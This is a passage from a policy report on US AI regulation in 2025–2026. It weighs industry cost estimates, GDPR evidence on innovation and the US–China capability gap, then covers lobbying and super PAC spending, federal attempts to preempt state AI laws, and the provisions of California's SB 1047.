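Arnon also made a very preliminary estimate that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years. A policy that only helps AI spread seems unlikely to save more than AI itself does. Timing may explain part of the mismatch. Wagener spread the gain evenly, at about 0.15% of GDP more each year, while Arnon expects AI to add only 0.09 percentage points to growth in 2027 and about 0.2 at its peak in the early 2030s.

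Six months earlier, Wagener had put the saving at up to $269 billion in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). The total more than doubled because he changed how he counted economic growth. In May he added a flat $120 billion of output a year, and in November he let the extra output build up to $659 billion by 2035. Letting growth accumulate is reasonable, but the change is unrelated to state laws. The contractor savings fell from $65 billion to $39 billion because he lowered the assumed productivity gain from 25% to 15%.

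Neither version subtracts the harm that state laws might prevent. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) pointed out that the $600 billion depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The figure was still part of the debate over preemption a year after CCIA published it.

### What earlier regulation did to innovation

There is better evidence that regulation can hold back an industry from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%.

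The apps that developers withdrew were plausibly junk, because a developer who knows that an app earns little will drop it rather than pay to make it comply. But nobody knows in advance which new apps will succeed, and the number that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run users lose about a third of the value they got from apps. The law covers any app that handles Europeans' data, so they had few unaffected apps to use as a comparison, and something else may have caused part of the decline.

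Investors pulled back as well. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman) compared venture capital deals in Europe and the United States. After GDPR, the monthly number of deals for EU start-ups fell by 26.1% relative to American ones, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The relative fall was 34% for early-stage deals. American investors seem to have become more reluctant too. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) found that in the European industries most exposed to the law, funding rounds with American but no European investors had a relative decline of 19.2%.

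This roughly fits the national-progress argument, since the region with the stricter rules lost ground to the other. But the costs fell most heavily on small and young companies. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers, and one in seven had removed an app because of GDPR's requirements and costs. An app with a few hundred users may never earn enough to pay for legal advice. SB 53 exempts companies of that size from its main duties, and The Future Society's estimate suggests that a frontier developer would barely notice the compliance costs. GDPR also reduced companies' income by restricting the use of personal data for advertising, and a duty to publish a safety framework does not have that effect.

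The GDPR studies therefore support exempting small developers, but they are a poor guide to how regulation affects large ones. Two of the mechanisms could still matter. Jia suggested that some investors hesitated because they could not tell how regulators would enforce the law, and a vague safety standard could have the same effect on investors in a large developer. Small companies also build products on the open models that large developers release. If Meta stopped releasing its models because of a rule, start-ups exempt from that rule would still lose them. The Chamber raised this kind of concern in its letter.

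French labour law is more like the AI laws in one respect, because its burden increases sharply at a size threshold. Companies with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other things. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that companies just below the threshold were less likely to innovate. These companies also responded less to growing export markets, apparently because they did not want to grow past the threshold. The rules work like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduce innovation by about 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

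Most of that loss comes from lower innovation per firm among companies above a certain size, so exempting small companies would not remove it. This is more worrying for AI regulation than the GDPR results. But the French rules act as a tax on growth, while the duties in SB 53 are much the same for a developer with $1 billion in revenue as for one with $50 billion, so a developer that has crossed the threshold has little reason to limit its growth. Aghion and colleagues also found that the damage was confined to incremental patents. Companies that were going to cross the threshold anyway preferred to do it with a bigger invention. If AI developers behaved the same way, safety rules would reduce minor improvements more than breakthroughs, though requiring a works council is very different from requiring a test for biological weapons.

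Porter and Van der Linde argued in 1995 that certain rules, such as those protecting the environment, can help innovation. Their idea, known as the Porter hypothesis, is that a rule makes companies look for cheaper ways to comply, and some of what they discover is valuable in its own right. Aghion and colleagues mention it alongside studies of employment law that reach conflicting results. In AI, a duty to monitor models would give developers a reason to make monitoring cheaper. That suggests compliance costs will fall, but it does not show that a safety rule would speed up AI progress as a whole.

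### Whether developers would leave

Kwon's letter conflated a loss to California with a loss to the United States. A company that moved from San Francisco to Texas would hurt California's economy and tax revenue, but its researchers would still be working in the United States. For the country to fall behind China, they would have to go abroad or get less done after the move. The threat to leave California therefore gives a governor good reason to listen, but it is a weak argument about national progress.

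Moving also helps only if the law depends on where a company's offices are. GDPR does not, so a company can escape it only by giving up its European users. Small app developers sometimes made that kind of choice when an app was not worth the trouble. To avoid a similar rule in California, a frontier developer would have to give up a great many paying customers, as well as the pool of engineers that Kwon described as a reason companies are there.

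OpenAI's conduct since California enacted SB 53 does not suggest that it wants to escape the law. In August 2026 it asked the state for additional requirements, and in September Lehane listed SB 53 among the laws it had supported. This evidence covers only one company and a fairly light law, since SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 did. Another developer could have moved staff or kept a model from Californians. A proper test would compare where developers above and below the revenue threshold hired people and released models before and after the law.

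### How large the lead over China is

Estimates of the American lead differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into an index of model capability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro model in April 2026. Caixin Global (2026) reported a third comparison, from Stanford University's yearly AI Index.

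| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best US and Chinese models on Epoch's index since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier on a set of benchmarks | About 8 months |
| Caixin Global, on Stanford's index | The performance of the top US and Chinese models | 2.7% |
| Epoch AI | The best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

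Stanford's 2.7% is a difference in performance. It looks small, but nobody can convert it into months without knowing how fast the scores improve. The last row concerns open models, which American companies also release, so it does not compare countries. It still matters for the argument because anyone in any country can download an open model.

Even for the same pair of models, the number of months depends on how one counts. The average gap between open and closed models is 8 points on Epoch AI's index, and another Epoch page shows the frontier rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, the gap is nearly seven months, not four. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains how such differences arise in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* New models arrive in jumps, so one can measure back to the frontier model just above the trailing model, to the one just below it, or along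 a smooth line fitted to all the frontier models. This gives someone who wants the lead to look small or large some choice of method.

CAISI compares publicly released models. If a law delayed a release, the measured lead would shrink even if the developer's best internal model was as far ahead as before.

The argument also assumes that China will not slow its own developers. The New York State Senate opinion piece *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* claims that China has far more national AI regulation than the United States and that this has not stopped it from catching up. If so, binding rules and fast progress can go together. But the number of rules matters less than what they do. A rule on what a chatbot may tell the public could delay a product without slowing the training of the underlying model, whereas a rule on dangerous capabilities might slow both.

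### What a four-week test would cost

If a law made every American developer wait four weeks for an outside test before releasing a frontier model, the effect on the American lead would depend mostly on what the developer's researchers did during the wait. SB 53 does not require such a wait.

If they keep working on the next model, each release arrives four weeks late, but the delays do not accumulate. A seven-month lead shrinks to about six months and stays there, and a four-month lead shrinks to about three. The loss is about 1.1 points on Epoch's index.

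If the test ties up the staff and computers needed for the next model, the delay repeats with each model. A developer that would have finished a new model every 26 weeks would need 30, slowing its progress by about 13%, from 14 index points a year to roughly 12. A Chinese rival that kept improving at 14 points a year would eventually catch up.

| | Starting lead of 4 months | Starting lead of 7 months |
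|---|---|---|
| Research continues during the test | Lead falls to 3.1 months | Lead falls to 6.1 months |
| Research stops for 4 weeks in every cycle | Lead gone after 2.5 years | Lead gone after 4.4 years |

The six-month cycle is an assumption, and so is the idea that a rival's speed does not depend on what American companies release. If Chinese developers learn from new American models, a late release would slow them a little too. The one-off loss is also small compared with the normal variation in the American lead, which has ranged from 4 to 14 months on Epoch's index since 2023.

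A repeated stop in research is much more serious, and opponents of a bill would be right to object to it, but legislators could address that objection in how they write the law. They could set a deadline for the tester and let research continue in the meantime, which would keep the slowdown close to the one in the top row.

### When the lead might be worth more than the rule

A careful defender of the argument could accept these numbers and still oppose the test. AI has begun to help with AI research. If that help becomes large enough, each advance will speed up the next, and a month lost at that point could matter far more than a month lost now. The rival is also an authoritarian state. Lehane warned in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the US by 2030, and he contrasted American AI with systems that a government could use to control its citizens and coerce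 other countries. If such a government gained a lasting advantage, no American safety law could undo it, so the defender would see staying ahead as a way to reduce risk.

Suppose a rule lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by *r* and raises the chance that the US loses its lead by *q*, and losing the lead is *k* times as bad as the catastrophe. The rule is worth having if *r* is greater than *k* × *q*. Someone who thinks losing the lead would be ten times as bad should still accept a rule that cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point if it raises the chance of losing the lead by less than a tenth of a point.

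Kwon estimated none of these quantities in his letter, and doing so would be very hard. But *q* clearly varies a lot between rules. It must be tiny for a duty to publish a safety framework, but could be substantial for a test that halts research several times a year. The national-progress argument may therefore be sound against one bill and close to worthless against another, even if the lead matters as much as Lehane claimed.

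A lead is also useful partly because a country can give up some of it to be more careful. A developer seven months ahead can test for a month and stay ahead, which a developer one week ahead cannot do. If no delay is ever acceptable, the lead still keeps a rival from getting there first, but it leaves no time for caution.

OpenAI gave a different reply in September 2026. Lehane wrote that being ahead technically "will matter little" if people, institutions and governments do not trust AI enough to adopt it, and he described strong safeguards as "part of the infrastructure required for widespread adoption". By this reasoning, safeguards could help national progress. A country whose hospitals and banks refuse to use its better models might get less out of AI than a country with slightly worse models that everyone uses.

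Arnon's economic model supports at least the claim that adoption matters. In it, the gain from AI equals the share of the economy it can affect, times the savings on each task, times the rate of adoption. Safeguards that raised adoption by a tenth would raise the whole gain by a tenth. By 2035 that increase would be worth about 0.15% of GDP, or $66 billion a year on the figures CCIA used. A rule that discouraged companies from using AI would reduce the gain in the same proportion as it reduced adoption.

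Lehane offered no evidence that safety rules increase adoption, and GDPR is a discouraging precedent. Janßen and colleagues estimate that total app use falls by 30.6% in the long run under GDPR, even though the law gave people much stronger rights over their data, which ought to have made apps easier to trust. They found that new apps attracted more users on average after the law, but they attribute this to higher development costs, which discourage developers from launching apps with modest prospects. Still, the trust effect could be larger for AI, because a hospital choosing a system to check prescriptions probably cares more about safeguards than someone downloading a game does.

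Lehane still warned against a federal law that would end up "driving innovation overseas", and he wanted any federal law to cover only the few laboratories with the most capable systems. He also called for compatible international standards, including on when development should slow or stop. Those standards would answer the objection about China if China kept to them.

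## Lobbying, election money and the campaign to override state laws

Lobbyists, trade groups and campaign donors carry these arguments to legislators. Since 2025, a main goal of companies that want lighter rules has been a federal law overriding state AI laws. Congress had not passed one by early December 2026, despite several attempts and heavy spending.

### What companies spend on lobbying

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Meta slightly outspent these three combined. In 2025 it spent $26.29 million, the most of any company, while Alphabet,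 Google's parent, spent $13.10 million and Microsoft $9.36 million, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

Anthropic and OpenAI started out spending much less on lobbying but are catching up. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years (Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* relays these figures from the Financial Times). Over the first nine months of the year, Anthropic, the company that talks most about safety, spent $5.64 million, compared with OpenAI's $3.75 million.

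POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* put the combined third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 61% on a year earlier. That total has been widely reported, but the three amounts above add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from tax law and the other two use the one in the lobbying statute. This makes the companies hard to compare, but it doesn't explain why the same three reports give two different totals, so the exact amount is harder to trust than the growth.

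It is also hard to tell how much of the money went into opposing safety rules, because companies must list the bills they discussed but not which side they took. Anthropic's list for the third quarter included chip export controls, child safety online and a bill on who pays for data centres' electricity. OpenAI discussed cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Both companies have proposed national safety requirements, and some of their lobbying presumably supports them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore went too far when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

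Issue One, a campaign group, counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress. Companies outside the technology industry lobby on AI too. Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

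Lobbying often fails. CCIA, the trade group behind the $600 billion estimate, opposed Connecticut's SB 5 at a committee hearing in March 2026 and in May asked the governor to veto it. He signed it anyway, Broadband Breakfast reports.

### Influence that spending totals miss

A company can also influence policy by supplying the experts and ideas that officials rely on, which may cost it very little. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues looked for such channels in 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They studied regulatory capture, which they define as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. This definition excludes successful lobbying for good laws, as well as bad laws that industry did not influence.

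The interviewees included a congressional staffer, a former staffer, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Four of the interviews were with experts at European organisations. The interviewer showed them a list of possible channels, asked which mattered most in AI policy and invited them to add others. Two researchers then classified the answers independently. These channels came up most often:

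| Channel | Roughly what it means | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems policymakers take up | 15 |
| Advocacy | Arguing directly to policymakers, as lobbyists do | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers whose work policymakers use | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what policymakers get to know | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from policymakers' respect for the industry | 7 |
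| Media capture | Influencing press coverage | 7 |

The numbers count the interviews in which a channel came up and don't measure how much it changed policy. The list shown to interviewees may also have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues chose experts partly by referral and convenience, and they contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the companies' own account is missing. The interviews also took place more than a year before the AI super PACs formed, and experts asked today might give election money more weight. The study's framework also includes gifts as a channel, which would cover privately funded trips for congressional staff. Staff disclose those trips separately from the companies' lobbying reports.

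Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had. The majority feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. In the classic theory of capture, by contrast, established firms welcome strict rules because they keep out newcomers. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic than most interviewees about the present, and in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* they describe the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

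### The attempts to override state laws

Federal law can override state law in two main ways. Ceiling preemption stops states from demanding more than the federal rule does, while floor preemption sets a federal minimum and leaves stronger state laws in place.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress made the first big attempt to override state AI laws by adding a ten-year moratorium on them to a large budget bill, with no federal rule to take their place. Governors, consumer advocates, child-safety groups and lawmakers from both parties objected that it would wipe out state protections before Congress had replaced them, according to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Supporters then tried and failed to add preemption to the yearly defence bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill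 Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

#### Pressure from the White House

President Trump next tried to override state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge those laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme, and it asked other agencies to consider withholding grants. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes opposition from both parties. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, argued that an executive order cannot block the states.

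He was probably right about the law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, also says the president has no power to eliminate state laws, and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, as saying that Congress has that power. A state law therefore stays in force until a court strikes it down. But a state that expects a lawsuit or a loss of grants may weaken its own law.

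The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may have prompted the change, but the timing does not prove it. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which laws like Colorado's would be invalid wherever they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law.

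Utah's HB 286, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it would have let whistleblowers sue. A House committee approved it without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate on 12 February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate. It might have failed anyway, but the letter could influence the outcome without legal force because the president's party controlled the chamber.

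On 20 March the White House published recommendations for Congress, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". States would keep their powers to protect children and consumers, prevent fraud, decide where data centres go and set rules for their own use of AI. The recommendations did not change the law, but they gave congressional Republicans a negotiating position. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* describes a plan to attach preemption of state laws to a package of popular child-safety bills.

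By June Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, was reportedly leading talks on a similar trade in the Senate. It would combine preemption with the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on age checks in app stores, and a bill on deepfakes. Her office said the preemption would displace only state laws covering the same subjects as the federal package. A White House official said the administration had no formal position on the proposals. House Republicans were working on their own child-safety package, which would probably leave out some of the Senate's main provisions.

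#### From a three-year freeze to a federal floor

The House produced the first proposal that paired preemption with strict duties for frontier developers. On 4 June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while states could still regulate how people use AI. The draft would displace existing laws as well as block new ones, though many reports called it a freeze on new laws. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Trahan's office named one such existing law, a California requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, and said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

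In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. On both points the draft was stricter than California's SB 53. But the federal duties and the freeze would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

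Two business groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that unions and consumer groups objected to the preemption, and that the Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge state laws in court well beyond its intended scope.

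Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. They introduced the safety provisions on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The bill would require model reports, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, and the duties increase with the developer's size, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains. It also includes the provisions described earlier for licensed verifiers and an emergency power to stop a model.

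Under section 9(b) of the July text, states could not create "new substantive obligations" for developers in three areas: how they disclose risks, how outsiders audit them and how they report incidents. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and set conditions for their own purchases. These exceptions are broad, but the three restricted areas are the core of the state frontier laws. The word "new" could be disputed in court, because it could mean duties that a state adds after the federal law takes effect, or any duties that go beyond the federal ones, including those already in state law.

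On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would change this clause to floor preemption, meaning the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

Illinois's audit requirement, which takes effect in January 2028, makes a good test of what each proposal would do to a stronger state law:

| Measure | Effect on Illinois's yearly outside audit |
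|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium (2025) | Suspended until about 2035, with no federal audit in its place |
| Executive Order 14365 | Still valid unless a court strikes it down, but Illinois risks a lawsuit and some federal money |
| White House framework (March 2026) | No change until Congress acts, then probably replaced by a lighter national standard |
| Senate talks (June 2026) | Survives unless the federal package also covers audits |
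| House draft (June 2026) | Replaced for three years by a federal audit every six months |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Possibly blocked, depending on what "new" means |
| FRONTIER Act, November outline | Survives if it is more protective than the federal audit |

### The case for one national rule

A developer trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere. Building separate versions for Illinois and Texas would be expensive, so the strictest state rule on model development tends to apply nationwide. Voters in other states have no say in that rule, even if it delays a model they want. The worst dangers also cross state borders, and the federal government has more intelligence about foreign attackers than any state. In an emergency, a company would rather report to one office that can act than to several that must first work out who is in charge.

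At a debate on 1 December 2026, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that what matters is a harmonised national approach. He cited laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they would need to do it. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia, who was arguing the other side, also wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The industry's case is also somewhat urgent, because every new state law gives another legislature something to defend and so makes a national rule harder to pass.

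Schruers's example concerns online services, though, and the state laws on frontier safety conflict much less. California, Illinois and Utah's failed bill all use the $500 million revenue threshold and have similar reporting duties. A developer might have to file similar documents with several states, which is annoying but cheap for a company of that size. The patchwork of frontier safety laws is mostly a prediction about laws that states have yet to write.

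The main argument against preemption is that a weak federal law could replace stronger state laws and stay in place for years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the proposed freeze. In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, described state lawmakers as a "backstop" during two decades in which Congress stalled on technology. Congress's pace in 2026 supports his view. Members had introduced at least 99 AI-related bills by October, according to POGO, but Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said in September that he had yet to see a serious one reach the House floor.

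This reply is decisive against the moratorium, which offered no protection in exchange for what it removed. It is weaker against the June draft, because people in most states had no frontier safety law to lose and Californians would have gained audits. The risk to them was that new dangers could later emerge that their state could not respond to, and that the federal duties might expire.

A federal floor deals with that risk but gives companies little of what they want. They would have to follow the federal rule plus every stronger state rule, and removing the weaker state rules would hardly help, because a developer that meets the federal standard would usually meet those already. A floor could also start new disputes. If one law requires a confidential incident report within a day and another requires a public one within 15 days, the first informs officials sooner and the second informs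 more people, so somebody would have to decide which is more protective.

Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, proposed that Congress copy the strongest state protections into federal law and let courts resolve any direct conflicts that remain. This would give companies a nearly uniform rule with little loss to the public, so a company that mainly objects to inconsistent state laws should find it attractive.

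### Election money in 2026

Super PACs try to change who holds office, whereas lobbyists have to work with whoever is already there. These committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The AI super PACs copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 campaigning against the industry's opponents and for its allies in both parties.

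Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light federal regulation. Its funders include a16z founder Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First formed a few months later to oppose it and supports stricter rules. Carson, whose objection to the June draft appears above, is one of Public First's co-founders. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the group, on the condition that none of it go to elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because money for a group's other work can free up donations for its campaigns.

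| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| New York's 12th District primary | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Bores |

Leading the Future had a win rate of 85%, compared with 59% for Public First, according to figures from a wire story in NDTV Profit. Two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled when the story was written.

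#### Why the win rates mislead

A group can raise its win rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. If it backs 40 certain winners and eight candidates in close races, and all eight lose, it can still advertise a success rate of 83%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found this pattern in the results of Fairshake, a crypto group. It won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive races.

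Leading the Future also supported many candidates in safe seats. Most of its bigger gambles failed, including its support for Republican House candidates in North Carolina and Montana, on whom it had spent more than $500,000 each, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. A few days before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The two win rates are therefore weak evidence of which group changed more results.

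Spending on safe seats can still gain a donor influence, since the winner may take the donor's calls and a friendly committee member can delay or soften a bill. But the donor can't enforce any bargain. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then publicly backed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

#### Two contests

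The most expensive AI contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District in June. Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, lost to Micah Lasher even though AI money supporting Bores was nearly twice the amount opposing him. No one knows whether he would have won without the advertisements against him, but Leading the Future could claim to have beaten a prominent advocate of regulation, and other legislators may have become warier of supporting it. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

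The victory also cost Leading the Future further donations from two backers. After the race, many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's support for the group, and he withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. In October the investor Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost with 46.5% of the vote although the state is heavily Republican. The Daily Caller News Foundation puts the support at just over $2 million, but that figure covers only one committee in Leading the Future's network.

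Her defeat probably had more to do with a bad year for Republicans than with AI money. In PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*, based on campaign filings to 13 November, the main Republican group in Senate races had spent 3% of its $345.1 million on the winning side, while the main Democratic group had spent all of its $281.5 million there. A few million dollars from an AI group could not do much against a swing of that size. Outside money is more likely to matter in a primary, where both candidates belong to the same party.

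#### What the campaign filings confirm

Federal filings confirm only part of the two groups' totals. Sledge found that both networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on the Bores race, which is close to the $23 million that the wire story's figures for that race add up to. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises the same analysis, reports that Leading the Future had spent another $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October. That brings the sum to $58.1 million, about half of the $117 million that the groups' totals imply. Public First's general-election spending, late advertisements, state races and running costs could account for the rest, but these figures do not confirm that.

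By 14 October, Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52.16 million, but $47 million of that was transfers to other committees, according to Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028*. Adding those transfers to what the other committees then spent would count the same money twice. The main committee had received $75.98 million by then, well below the $140 million in commitments the group had announced. Bot Mutiny reports that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

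Both AI groups were small compared with the largest donors. Fairshake spent $166 million and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. Public opinion may also have limited the two AI groups, since two-thirds of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. The candidates Public First helped elect to the House included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047.

### The position in December 2026

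According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Besides the federal floor, her version would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. The Senate talks had not produced a law, and the executive order was still the administration's main tool against the states.

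Even in a Democratic Congress, her bill would generally need 60 votes in the Senate, and so at least four Republicans. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, stressed this requirement after the election. The bill would also need the signature of a president who had asked for minimal burdens, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Opponents need to block the bill at only one stage, so access to a few senators can be worth more than having backed many winning candidates.

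The companies face the same obstacles when they seek preemption, because that also takes an act of Congress. If they block every federal bill, the state laws stay in force and more will probably follow, especially since Democrats now hold 30 governorships. This gives the industry a reason to accept some federal duties in exchange for a uniform rule. Trahan's new version would impose the duties without providing much uniformity, so the companies most concerned about differing state laws may have little reason to support it.

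State legislators are pursuing their own bills before the outcome is known. In Utah, Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session, when he will be a state senator. He beat the incumbent, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, four months after the White House called the bill unfixable.

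## State safety laws: what was removed, what passed and who supported it

The state laws at stake in the preemption fight mostly derive from SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, and New York and Illinois followed with their own laws. Some companies and trade groups objected to specific clauses in writing, so readers can compare what legislators removed with what the industry had asked for.

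### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train, according to the final text reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). A company that fine-tuned another developer's covered model, meaning trained it further on new data, took on the bill's duties only if it spent more than $10 million on computing to do so. The bill had no revenue threshold, so a start-up with a large enough training budget would have had the same duties as Google.

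Before training a model, a developer had to have protections against theft, be able to shut the model down promptly and write a safety framework, which the bill called a safety and security protocol. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure or from crimes the model committed with little human oversight, or similarly grave harm. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

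That ban was the strictest part of the bill, but no official had to approve a model first. The developer judged whether the ban applied, and the attorney general could challenge that judgement in court.

The shutdown provision required developers to have an off switch but did not specify when they had to use it. Each developer would describe the conditions for a shutdown in its own protocol. The switch needed to work only on training runs and copies that the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to recall models that other people had downloaded.

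From January 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. A senior executive would have signed a yearly statement to the attorney general, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the limits would have been $100 million and $300 million. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) gave maximum penalties of $50,000 and $100,000, but in the bill's text those amounts apply to auditors and to companies that rent out computing clusters.

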